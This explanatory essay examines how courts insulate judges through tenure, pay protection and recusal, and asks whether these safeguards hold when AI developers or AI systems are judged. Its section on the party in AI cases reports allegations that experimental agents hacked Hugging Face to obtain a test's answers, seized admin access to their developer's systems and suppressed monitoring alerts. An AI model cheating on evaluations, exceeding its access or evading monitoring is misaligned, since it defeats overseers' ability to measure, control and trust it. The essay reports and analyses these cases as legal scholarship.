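# Insulating judges from those they judge, and whether the protections hold against AI systems

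## Insulating judges: the idea, and what changes when an AI system is judged

Courts and public agencies try to protect decision-makers from influence by the people whose cases they decide. They give judges secure posts, take them off cases in which they have a stake, draw jurors by lot and forbid lawyers to contact the judge privately. Insulation here means any rule or arrangement that makes it harder for a judged party, or someone acting for it, to influence the decision outside the open proceeding. The judged party is the person, company or AI system whose conduct the case is about. It may argue forcefully in the open proceeding because whatever it presents there becomes part of the record, the evidence and argument formally before the decision-maker, which every side can see and answer.

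An adjudicator is anyone whose job is to decide a case, such as a judge, a juror, an agency hearing officer or an arbitrator. The word "judge" can also reasonably cover auditors who inspect a company and software that grades other software.

### Independence, impartiality and accountability

Judges are independent if they are free from pressure, impartial if they have no side in the dispute, and accountable if they have to answer for their errors. A judge with a post for life who owns shares in the defendant company is independent but not impartial. An impartial judge who faces angry voters next month lacks independence.

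American law has rules that serve judges' independence and rules that serve their accountability. In *Judicial Independence in the United States*, a survey written around 2000, Gur-Arie and Wheeler arrange these rules along a continuum. At one end, secure tenure, protected pay and courts that run their own administration serve independence. At the other, legislative oversight and the methods of selecting, disciplining and removing judges serve accountability. Rules on ethics and conflicts of interest sit in the middle and serve both.

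Judicial independence can conflict with accountability. If a federal trial judge and an elected state trial judge hand down the same badly reasoned, unpopular ruling, a higher court may reverse either of them, but the state judge is far more likely to lose office over it. Only Congress can remove the federal judge, by impeachment, and it had removed seven in the country's history when Gur-Arie and Wheeler wrote. Most state judges serve terms of 4 to 15 years and then need some form of popular vote to stay, and voters have removed judges over unpopular decisions. But voters who can remove a judge for a bad ruling can also remove one for a correct ruling they dislike. Most American jurisdictions have accepted that risk. By Gur-Arie and Wheeler's count, only about three percent of the country's judges had life tenure and salaries that could not be reduced.

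Independence also has to be independence from somebody. Cameron (2002), in *Judicial Independence*, borrowed a test for it from the way political scientists study power. In his example, an interest group, a wealthy individual and a judge each want one of two outcomes. If all three want the same outcome and get it, an observer learns nothing about who controls the court. If the group and the judge prevail over the individual, then the individual lacked power, but the group may still have dictated the result or shaped what the judge wanted. Only a case in which the judge prevails over the group starts to rule out the group's control. The general method is to vary what one actor wants, hold everyone else's wishes constant, and see whether outcomes change.

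Cameron's test has a weakness that is important for AI. If a party has already shaped the judge's preferences, the two will agree, and their agreement will look the same as if the judge had reached it freely. The test also cannot distinguish a bribe from a good argument, since both change outcomes, which is why the definition of insulation refers to influence outside the open proceeding.

Insulation also does not make anyone a good judge. It protects whatever views the judge already holds, including an automated grader's bias towards its own output. This is largely why Cameron treats independence as a means to other ends.

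### How a judged party can reach a judge

A party can try to influence a judge in roughly seven ways. Each has a standard protection, which depends on the party being limited in some way.

| Route | Protection that answers it | It works as long as the party... |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and threat | Secure tenure and pay, with limits on gifts and outside income | has no other hold over the judge's career or comfort |
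| Shared interest | Recusal: the judge withdraws because of a stake or an appearance of bias | is separate enough from the judge for a tie to stand out |
| Choice of judge | Random assignment of cases and selection of jurors by lot | cannot influence the whole pool at once |
| Private contact | A ban on ex parte contact: communication about a case that the other side does not know of or cannot answer | has to make an approach that somebody could notice |
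| Surrounding information | Admonition (telling jurors to avoid outside information) and sequestration (housing them apart from public, press and devices) | uses channels that jurors can recognise and that officials can cut off |
| Volume of argument | Caps on pages and speaking time | loses influence when it loses space |
| The judge's helpers | Confidentiality and conflict rules for clerks and staff | is not itself one of the helpers |

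Some protections work on several routes at once. A panel of judges raises the number of people a party must win over, and anonymity hides whom to approach. Agencies that separate their investigators from their adjudicators keep one side of the case from taking part in the decision. Caps on argument differ from the other protections in the table because they restrict material that is on the record. They are included because an adjudicator who cannot read everything decides based on whatever they happened to read.

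Most of these routes are subtler than bribery. By the 1930s the Department of Justice was managing the federal courts' money while its lawyers appeared before those courts more often than anyone else. Gur-Arie and Wheeler found that retaliation through the budget had been rare, but the department had the means to do it. In 1939 Congress moved management of the courts' money to an office supervised by judges.

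They also describe a dispute over private seminars for judges, run by organisations that appear to have policy preferences on commonly litigated questions. Defenders of the seminars argued that judges weigh competing views for a living. Critics replied that the scepticism judges develop this way may fail in highly technical fields, where they cannot easily tell that the information is skewed. The concern was about who explains the subject to judges, and it applied even if no one offered them anything improper.

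### What the protections take for granted

Each of these measures makes one route of influence harder, slower or more visible, but none makes influence impossible. Federal judges may not accept a fee for giving a speech, for example, so a company that wants to pay one has to find a riskier way. They must step aside from a case if they own even one share in a party to it. They must also file yearly reports of their holdings that anyone can inspect, so an opponent can catch a conflict that the judge overlooked or kept quiet about.

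Cameron argues that formal protections are valuable mainly because they draw bright lines, which let voters and other officials see when a government has overstepped. This helps only if somebody reacts. Argentina had such lines, but strong presidents still fired high-court justices at will. In England, a government could influence judges without crossing any line. Cameron cites research by Salzberger and Fenn, who found that appeal judges who consistently ruled against the government were less likely to be promoted to the country's highest court. Cameron concludes that formal protections are neither necessary nor sufficient for independence, though he would be surprised if they made no difference.

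So a protection rests on two assumptions. Cost, delay or exposure must matter to the party, and onlookers must be able to notice a breach and be willing to act on it. Rule-makers seldom spell out the first assumption because it is so ordinary with human parties. A litigant has limited time and money, and to pressure a judge must find out who the judge is, make an approach, and risk being reported by the judge or a clerk. An AI system may face much weaker versions of these limits, or none of them.

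### Who is the party when an AI system is judged?

The party in court is the AI system's developer, or the person or firm that used it, rather than the system itself. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over about two and a half days, according to the filing as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists only the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and a hundred placeholder defendants. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The remedies it seeks are all aimed at organisations with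 bank accounts and officers: court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

Florida took the same approach in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) lists five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman.

California and OpenAI describe the July attack differently, but on both accounts the agents did things the company had not told them to do. Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) spoke of "misaligned model activity", meaning behaviour that departs from the company's instructions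 or goals, and said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. The court will have to decide what OpenAI is liable for.

That gap between developer and system is sometimes wide. According to the complaint, swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, which almost certainly did not serve the company's interests. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It says it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

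This matters for insulation because legal penalties fall on the developer. The threat of a fine or a contempt order may stop an executive from approaching a judge, but it restrains an AI system only as far as the developer controls that system. A developer could obey every rule on contact with judges while one of its systems broke them. The interests of developer and system can also diverge the other way, when a company badly wants to win a case but its system has no tendency to help.

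The developer also holds most of the evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80-odd incidents. He also alleges, in passages quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

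Outside court, the AI system is itself the party being judged. Evaluators test a model's abilities and conduct before or after release, auditors examine how it behaves in use, and automated graders, many of them also AI models, score its answers. These adjudicators have few of the protections that judges have, and the system has no career to lose. In the July attack, for example, Hugging Face said its investigation indicated that the agents were trying to obtain answers to a cybersecurity test. If so, a system under evaluation broke into a third company to get its examiner's answers.

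### Fast, persuasive and ubiquitous

An AI system differs in three properties from the parties the older rules were meant for. A protection can be tested against each property separately, by assuming the other two are at an ordinary human level.

A protection passes the fast test if it still works against a party that can write and act far faster than the adjudicator can read or the other side can reply. The relevant speed is throughput, the amount of argument a party produces in a given time. In September 2026 OpenAI began selling a tier of its GPT-6 Astra model that produces 300 tokens a second, at six times the standard price, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the launch. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so one minute of output is about 13,500 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need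 about 54 minutes to read it. Many copies can also run at once, as the 700 agents did.

A protection passes the persuasive test if it still works when a party can sway an adjudicator more than a skilled human advocate could with the same evidence. Researchers have begun to measure how persuasive AI systems are. Any rule that relies on judges or jurors to notice and discount slanted material is vulnerable to such a party.

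A protection passes the ubiquitous test if it still works when the party is already present, before any case begins, in most of the places where an adjudicator looks for information or help. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of working-age people worldwide, and 31.3% in the United States, used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures were 18.8% and 33.0%, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). If jurors used these tools at the second-quarter US rate, a jury of twelve picked at random would include about four users, and the chance of having none would be below one percent. This probably understates the exposure, because Microsoft's measure covers selected websites and apps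 and leaves out AI features inside other software, such as office programs, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes.

People can use a chatbot without being influenced by it. Someone who asks for a recipe, for example, has not heard the developer's side of a lawsuit. The 1.2 billion people also use OpenAI's released products, whereas the models behind the July attack were experimental versions. The two may belong to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry, but researchers have to find out case by case how far a family also shares leanings.

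Testing the properties separately helps because a rule can be safe against one and weak against another. The ban on speaking fees holds against all three, because a payment from a company to a judge is the same payment however quick, convincing or widespread the company's software is. The defence of private seminars is much weaker. It assumes that judges can see through a slanted account of a technical subject, which is harder when the teacher is more persuasive. It also assumes that they know when they are in a seminar and who is paying for it. A judge who puts the same technical question to an AI system made by the defendant may not think of the answer as coming from a party to the case.

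## Secure tenure and pay

A government that can dismiss judges or cut their pay can get the decisions it wants without mentioning a case. Judges know who controls their posts and can usually guess what that person wants. A judge can give way without being threatened or bribed, so an investigator would find nothing to report, and a ban on pressure would achieve little. Secure tenure and protected pay remove the means of pressure, whatever the government wants.

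### The Act of Settlement, Article III and Hamilton

The Stuart kings of England kept many judges in office only "during pleasure", meaning for as long as the king liked. James II dismissed judges who would not accept his claim that he could exempt people from acts of Parliament. The Act of Settlement 1701 let judges keep their posts during good behaviour and required fixed salaries. It also allowed the two houses of Parliament to jointly ask the Crown to remove a judge.

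Britain did not give judges in its American colonies the same security, and the Declaration of Independence lists the king's control over their tenure and salaries among its grievances. Article III of the US Constitution gives federal judges their offices "during good Behaviour" and forbids Congress to reduce their pay while they serve.

Alexander Hamilton defended these clauses in 1788 in two of the Federalist essays, which argued for ratifying the Constitution. Federalist 78 starts from the weakness of courts, which command no soldiers, control no public money and need the executive to enforce their judgments. Its second premise is that the Constitution forbids certain laws and that courts must refuse to apply them. So judges will sometimes have to rule against the people who run the other two branches.

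The third premise is that a judge who needs reappointment will hesitate to displease whoever grants it. If the executive or the legislature held that power alone, Hamilton expected "an improper complaisance to the branch which possessed it". If they shared it, judges would avoid displeasing either, and if the people held it, judges would court popularity. He also argued that few people have both the learning and the integrity for the job, and that a temporary post would not tempt them away from a profitable legal practice.

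In Federalist 79, Hamilton wrote that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will", so a legislature that could not dismiss a judge might still control him by cutting his pay. Since inflation can reduce the value of a fixed salary, the Constitution lets Congress raise judges' pay but not lower it. Hamilton also defended the lack of any power to remove judges for inability. He thought partisans would abuse such a power, because nobody could say exactly where ability ends.

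### Life terms, fixed terms, reappointment and election

Most countries and most American states have not copied Article III in full. The main alternatives differ in who can end a judge's career and when the judge has most reason to think about that risk.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether the judge stays | When pressure is likely to peak |
|---|---|---|
| Life term, as for US federal judges | Nobody, short of impeachment | When the judge hopes for promotion |
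| Single fixed term, as on Germany's Constitutional Court (12 years) | Nobody during the term | Near the end, when the judge may want another job |
| Renewable appointment | A governor, legislature or commission | As the term runs out |
| Election | Voters | As polling day approaches |

A single fixed term gives most of the protection of a life term and brings in new judges regularly. Its weakness is that a judge's next employer may be a government or company that appears in their court.

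### How judges behave when their posts are at risk

Hamilton's third premise is a prediction about behaviour, and it is hard to test on judges who already have life tenure. Graves, Howard and Corley (2014), in *Judicial Independence: Evidence from a Natural Experiment*, tested it using recess appointments. A president can appoint a judge without the Senate's approval while the Senate is in recess, but the appointment lapses at the end of the Senate's next session. To stay, the judge needs the goodwill of both the president and the Senate. Once the Senate confirms the appointment, the same judge has life tenure.

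Graves and colleagues compared federal appeals judges' votes during their temporary appointments with their votes over a similar period after confirmation, and found "substantial differences". Comparing the same judges over time holds background and ideology roughly constant, and the researchers also used a control model to check whether the differences merely reflected judges settling into the job. The sample leaves out judges who failed to win confirmation. If the most accommodating judges were more likely to be confirmed, the study would overstate the effect, though by one count the Senate has confirmed about 85 percent of judges appointed this way.

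Judges who depend on the other branches of government for reappointment show a similar pattern. Shepherd (2009), in *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?*, found that they increasingly favoured government litigants as reappointment approached. The effect disappeared in their last term before mandatory retirement, which is hard to explain if they simply agreed with the government.

The effect may appear in only some kinds of cases. *Racial Bias in Criminal Appeals* (Harvey and Yntiso, 2021) found that when reappointment was pending, appellate justices cast 49 to 52 percent fewer votes for Black defendants appealing before all-white panels. Votes in other criminal appeals did not change, so an average across all cases could have hidden the effect.

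Elected trial judges become harsher as elections approach. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s, where voters decide yes or no on keeping each sitting judge. They attributed at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to the approach of elections. They argue that voters know little about judges and are more likely to hear about a sentence that was too light than one that was too heavy, so a single notorious case can cost a judge the seat. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found that judges in Washington State gave sentences for serious crimes about 10 percent longer at the end of their electoral cycle than at its start, and that sentences above the official guideline range became 50 percent more common.

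Harvey and Yntiso, however, found no additional effect of a coming election on criminal appeals. Perhaps appeals attract less public attention than sentencing does.

American immigration judges show how an employer can shift decisions without discussing them. These judges decide whether noncitizens may stay in the country, but they work for the Justice Department, part of the executive branch. In October 2018 the department told each of them to complete at least 700 cases a year, with no more than 15 percent overturned on appeal. Those who fell short would get a poor performance rating. The policy had an ordinary justification, since the courts had a huge backlog and a congressional watchdog had recommended targets for completing cases.

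In *How the Trump Administration's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging*, Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues compared hundreds of thousands of decisions from shortly before and after the change, matched so that the two groups were similar. Removal orders rose, both against people who missed their hearings and in cases that judges decided on the merits. The rise was largest among judges who had been least inclined to order removal. Haste may explain some of the overall rise, because ordering an absent person's removal closes a case quickly. Either way, the threat to judges' jobs changed the outcomes of cases, although the policy did not tell judges which way to rule.

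The evidence on pay is thinner. In *How Much Should Judges Be Paid?* (2012), Anderson and Helland used differences in real salaries among state appellate judges from 1977 to 2007. Pay had a small but statistically significant effect on whether judges left and a small effect on the background of those who joined. In a more limited analysis, California trial judges were far more sensitive to pay. These results bear on Hamilton's point about recruitment, but not on his main worry, that a judge facing a pay cut would vote differently.

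Governments can also ignore written guarantees, as Argentina's did. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, compared constitutional rules with judges' independence in practice across many countries. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and they worked in combination. That finding suggests that protected pay adds little by itself, and that secure tenure needs a selection process that the government does not control alone.

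### Are secure judges idle or unaccountable?

A judge whom nobody can dismiss may stop working hard, stay on after their abilities fail, or treat personal opinions as law. Carrington and Cramton (2009) make this complaint about the US Supreme Court in *Judicial Independence in Excess*. They accept that judges who apply existing law need independence, but argue that people who make new law in a democracy should answer to the public. In their view, the Court now mostly makes new law and neglects the humbler work of deciding ordinary cases.

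The usual reply is that judges can be accountable for their rulings without fearing for their jobs. They hear argument in public and give written reasons, and a higher court can reverse them. Elections are a poor substitute because voters can't review most rulings. Pennsylvania's voters could not check 22,095 cases, and the judges seem to have responded to the few that might make the news.

This reply works well for trial judges but much less well for a country's highest court, whose decisions nobody can reverse. For that court, a single long term seems better than elections. Cases about AI systems will raise questions of both fact and law, since a court may have to decide what an agent did and what the law of negligence requires of its developer.

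### Mexico's elections and the American agencies

Mexico has moved furthest towards electing judges. A constitutional amendment in 2024 ended the tenure of the existing federal judges and replaced appointment with popular vote. In June 2025 voters chose all nine Supreme Court justices and about half of the other federal judges, some 880 posts in all. Turnout was about 13 percent. Mexican newspapers reported that people had handed out printed lists of preferred candidates and that all nine winning justices appeared on such lists. The amendment also created an elected tribunal that can discipline and remove judges.

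In the United States the change has come in agencies, where officials decide many cases that never reach a court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, investigates companies for unfair or deceptive practices and can rule against them in its own proceedings. Congress had allowed the president to remove the FTC's five commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 President Trump fired two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds.

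In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who has to act through subordinates and must be free to remove them. He classed the FTC's binding rulemaking, in-house adjudication and lawsuits against companies all as executive. He also disputed that agencies like the FTC are independent at all, arguing that shielding them from the president often just leaves them more subservient to Congress.

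The ruling matters to adjudicators mainly because it treats agencies' in-house adjudication as executive power. The Court said it was not ruling on the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, and on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why the majority's logic would spare the Tax Court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the *Slaughter* ruling may also affect administrative law judges, the hearing officers who decide disputes inside agencies.

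Administrative law judges' protections against removal were already under challenge. JURIST's *US DOJ finds removal restrictions for administrative law judges unconstitutional* (2025) reports that the Justice Department reached that conclusion in February 2025, and that the judges' association replied that they "should be free from political pressures". In *VHS Acquisition Subsidiary No. 7 v. National Labor Relations Board*, a federal court agreed with a hospital that the labour board's judges had unconstitutional protection. The hospital was challenging the tenure of the judge in its own case, and any company facing an agency, including an AI developer, could try the same.

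In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, ruled that the government could fire two immigration judges at will. The same reasoning could apply to more than 1,000 administrative law judges and about 10,000 other adjudicators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026). The board's own members have no job security either. The president removed a Democratic member in 2025, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear her case the day after *Slaughter*.

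The question is still open. *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections* (Office of Senator Van Hollen) describes a brief in which members of Congress who support the fired judges argue that *Slaughter* concerned agency heads and does not control cases about lower-ranking officials. The full Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such disputes, will hear argument on 10 December 2026, according to *Quick Take* (Ricketts, 2026). In October, a trial judge rejected the administration's constitutional argument in a fired prosecutor's case (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*).

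In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned, about 38 percent of the number serving beforehand, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) by TRAC, a project that collects court records. Some of the firings fell mainly on judges who often ruled for immigrants. Schuettler's *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates* (2025) reports that the judges fired in New York on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5 percent of the time, more than 20 percentage points above the city's earlier average. The pattern was less clear in San Francisco, where five of seven fired judges granted relief more often than their colleagues but one had the lowest rate in the court, according to ABA Journal's *Trump administration fires immigration judges, even as it seeks to hire more*.

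Denial rates also rose among most of the judges who stayed. TRAC followed 130 who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average. These figures cannot establish that fear caused the increase, because grant rates had been falling since before Trump returned to office, and immigration policy and the mix of cases changed too. In a press release on its record of nearly 974,000 completed cases, the office that runs these courts credits its workforce with restoring "integrity, impartiality, and efficiency" (EOIR, 2026).

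### Tenure when an AI developer is in court

An AI developer normally cannot dismiss the judge who hears its case, because it does not employ the judge. But it may influence whoever appoints and dismisses judges, and secure tenure limits what that influence can achieve. Before *Slaughter*, a developer that wanted an FTC commissioner removed needed the president to cite a lawful cause. Now it only needs to persuade the president, who can dismiss a commissioner without cause. If judges have life tenure, the same influence could affect the next appointment but could not remove the judge now hearing the case. Tenure therefore becomes more valuable as developers gain influence over governments.

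AI's speed matters mainly because it makes judges easier to monitor. Blasingame and colleagues attribute immigration judges' earlier freedom partly to the difficulty of monitoring officials with so many cases. An AI system that can read every ruling and rank every judge by outcome removes much of that difficulty. The government has already shown interest in such rankings. In an official memo quoted by the ABA Journal, it warned that "statistically improbable outcome metrics" could justify "potential action" against a judge. A ranking is of little use against a judge with life tenure, except in decisions about promotion. Life tenure therefore still protects judges when AI speeds up monitoring, but renewable posts protect them less than they did when nobody had time to read the files.

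Elected judges are the most exposed to a persuasive party. If Huber and Gordon are right that one notorious case can decide a judge's future, a campaign only needs to find that case and present it well. An AI system could search a judge's whole record for it and write a different version for each group of voters. In an election like Mexico's, with low turnout and hundreds of unfamiliar candidates, the campaign would not have to convince many people. A judge who expects such a campaign might yield to the pressure before it starts, as judges already seem to do with ordinary campaigns.

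Life tenure removes that threat but does not stop judges from being influenced by what is around them. Berdejó and Chen (2017), in *Electoral Cycles among US Courts of Appeals Judges*, found that federal appeals judges' rate of dissent rose from 6 percent to nearly 12 percent in the quarter before a presidential election and fell back immediately afterwards. The judges also voted more along partisan lines before the election. In an earlier version of the paper, Berdejó and Chen reported that the change was concentrated in closely contested states and in places with the most campaign advertising. They think the campaign makes judges more conscious of their party loyalties. If advertising aimed at the general public can do this to judges with life tenure, then tenure partly fails the persuasive test, and it fails the ubiquitous test for the same reason. A guaranteed salary does not affect what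 a judge reads or which software the judge consults.

Outside court, the party being judged may employ the judge. A developer that hires a firm to audit its AI system can decline to hire that firm again, and it can replace an automated grader that scores its models badly. Hamilton wanted to keep this kind of power over judges away from presidents and legislatures. An audit contract that the developer could not cancel, with the fee settled in advance, would partly copy Article III's protections. The auditor would still want the next contract, which is the argument for paying auditors from a central pool.

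## No one may judge their own case: the rules of recusal

Secure tenure protects judges from other people's power, but not from their own interests. A separate rule keeps judges out of cases in which they have an interest. Lawyers call it *nemo iudex in causa sua*, Latin for "no one is a judge in their own cause", and a version of it appears in the sixth-century code of the Roman emperor Justinian. Courts apply it today through recusal, when the judge withdraws, and disqualification, when somebody else removes the judge from the case.

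In its narrowest form, the rule bars judges from deciding cases in which they are a party. Broader versions also bar judges who have a financial or personal stake in the result, and the broadest bars those who merely appear biased. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, treats the narrowest form as the supposed core of the rule and the rest as extensions. Each extension covers more conflicts of interest but also disqualifies more judges who would have decided fairly.

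### How the rule grew

In 1606 the London College of Physicians fined and later imprisoned Thomas Bonham, a Cambridge-trained doctor, for practising in the city without its licence. Bonham sued, and in *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610) Chief Justice Edward Coke sided with him, partly because the college's officers could not be "judges, ministers, and parties" at once. The officers tried the doctors and carried out the sentences, and the college kept part of the fines. Vermeule points out that this money presumably went to the college's treasury, not to the officers, and that Coke objected at least as much to the power to imprison. An AI model that grades its own answers is in much the same position as the college.

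In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares worth several thousand pounds in the canal company he had ruled for. It did so even though Lord Campbell said nobody could suppose that the shares had influenced Cottenham. The Lords then considered the dispute afresh and also decided for the company.

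The stake in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) was much smaller. The mayor of an Ohio village tried people accused of breaking the Prohibition laws, and received a fee only if he convicted them. He made $12 from Tumey's conviction and about $100 a month from such cases. The village also kept half of the fines, and he was responsible for its finances. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction without asking whether the $12 had swayed him. It was enough that the arrangement offered a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge".

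In November 1998, Lord Hoffmann was one of three Law Lords, in a panel of five, who ruled that Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet had no immunity from extradition to Spain. The human rights group Amnesty International had joined the case to argue for that result, and Hoffmann was an unpaid director of a charity it controlled. The Lords set the ruling aside even though Hoffmann had no money at stake. They explained in *Pinochet (No 2)* (1999) that a judge who promotes the same cause as a party, alongside that party, has a disqualifying interest. A new panel also allowed the extradition to go ahead, though on far fewer charges.

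*Caperton v. Massey* (2009) concerned a judge who had benefited from campaign spending before he heard the case. A West Virginia jury had awarded $50 million against Massey, a coal company. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million supporting Brent Benjamin's campaign for the state's highest court. Benjamin won, refused to withdraw from the case, and joined a 3–2 majority that threw out the award. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he should have stepped aside because the size and timing of the spending created a serious risk of bias, though it did not find that he was actually biased. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, listed 40 questions that this test left unanswered. When the state court reheard the appeal without Benjamin, Massey won again.

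Unconflicted judges reached much the same result in *Dimes*, *Pinochet* and *Caperton*. Three famous appeals cannot show how often a conflict changes an outcome, but they show that courts enforce the recusal rule without evidence that the conflict changed the result. Enforcing the rule gives the losing side a decision it cannot blame on the judge's interests.

### The American statute

Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code governs when federal judges must recuse themselves. It combines a general test of whether a judge appears impartial with a list of specific grounds for recusal.

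| Ground | What triggers it | Can the parties waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The judge's impartiality "might reasonably be questioned" | Yes, after full disclosure on the record |
| Bias or private knowledge | Personal bias about a party, or personal knowledge of disputed facts | No |
| Earlier role | The judge worked on the matter as a lawyer or government adviser, or was a witness to it; in private practice, a colleague's work at the time also counts | No |
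| Money | The judge, or a spouse or minor child at home, owns any part of a party or has another interest that the result could substantially affect | No |
| Family | The judge's spouse or a close relative of either is a party, a party's officer, a lawyer in the case or a likely witness | No |

An ownership interest counts "however small", so a single share is enough. The statute exempts shares held through a mutual fund, unless the judge helps to manage the fund. A judge who owns one share of Alphabet, Google's parent company, therefore cannot hear a case against Alphabet, while a colleague whose retirement fund holds thousands of dollars' worth can. Shares in a company that is not a party matter only if the result could substantially affect them. A judge with shares in Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would have to decide whether a case against OpenAI could have that effect.

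A judge who discovers a shareholding after spending substantial time on a case may sell the shares and keep the case, unless the outcome could have substantially affected the shares' value.

In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that even strong opinions generally do not count as bias if a judge forms them from the evidence in a case, because forming them is part of the job. A federal judge in Georgia likewise stayed on a case in December 2025 after reporting the plaintiffs' lawyer to the state bar over suspected AI hallucinations (false material that an AI system invents) (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Judge's Having Referred Lawyer to State Bar for Alleged AI Hallucinations Doesn't*, 2025). If the referral had forced him out, lawyers could have removed a judge by misbehaving. A Florida judge did withdraw from a suit over a fatal Tesla crash, after a live microphone picked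 up remarks that Tesla said showed bias against the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk (Bolado, *Judge Recuses In Tesla Crash Suit After Musk Remarks*, 2026).

### Judges who rule on themselves, and parties who exploit it

A judge whose impartiality is in doubt is usually the first to decide whether to withdraw. A higher court can review that decision but gives it considerable deference, and nobody reviews a Supreme Court justice's decision. The usual justifications for letting judges rule on their own recusal are that using a second judge would take time and money, and that the second judge would know less about the case. Orth (2023) argues that a state's highest court has no constitutional power to disqualify one of its own justices, even if that justice asks the court to decide.

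Self-policing also depends on judges noticing their conflicts. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court adopted software that compares the parties and lawyers in each case with lists from the justices' offices, and it began requiring parties to supply their stock symbols. Howe notes in *Supreme Court updates recusals process* that, according to a watchdog group, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito still owned individual stocks. A month earlier, Alito had withdrawn from an oil case less than a week before argument because a company whose stock he owned was still involved in the lower court. The software should catch that sort of oversight, but it can't detect a friendship or past conversation that nobody has listed.

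Karp (2026), in *ABA Says Attys Must Reveal When A Judge Needs To Recuse*, reports that the American Bar Association told lawyers in April that they must disclose information that could disqualify a judge. But a party that wants a different judge can also use such information to its advantage. The party can withhold a complaint until the case is going badly, or deliberately create a conflict by hiring a lawyer whose cases the judge cannot hear.

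Courts can make it pointless to hire a lawyer just to force a judge's recusal. An order by Chase (2025), the chief judge of a Florida court, covers two lawyers whose presence normally sends a case to the next judge in rotation. If either joins a case in which a known recusal order is already in effect, the case stays with its current judge.

### When every judge has a conflict

In the 1970s Congress blocked scheduled pay rises for federal judges in four successive years. Thirteen judges sued, arguing that this broke the constitutional ban on cutting their pay. Every federal judge stood to gain if they won, so no federal judge was disinterested. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the Supreme Court heard the case anyway under the rule of necessity. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes an earlier court's summary of the rule: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." The justices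 ruled for the judges on two of the years and against them on the other two.

Vermeule doubts that the courts had to hear the case. Courts often decline cases for practical reasons, and the judges could have taken their complaint to Congress. He thinks the best defence of *Will* is that protecting judges' pay also protects the public, by making it harder for politicians to punish courts.

A case can also end without a hearing when too few justices are free of conflicts. The Supreme Court needs six of its nine members to hear a case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Five Justices Sit Out as Court Affirms Coates Copyright Win* (2025), five justices withdrew in May 2025 from a plagiarism suit against the journalist Ta-Nehisi Coates and several companies, and a statute then required the remaining four to affirm the lower court's ruling. Several of the five had book deals with the publisher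 Penguin Random House. Techdirt's *When Half The Supreme Court Has Book Deals With The Same Publisher* asks whether the Court can ever hear a case involving that publisher. If it cannot, lower-court rulings in the publisher's cases become final whether it wins or loses.

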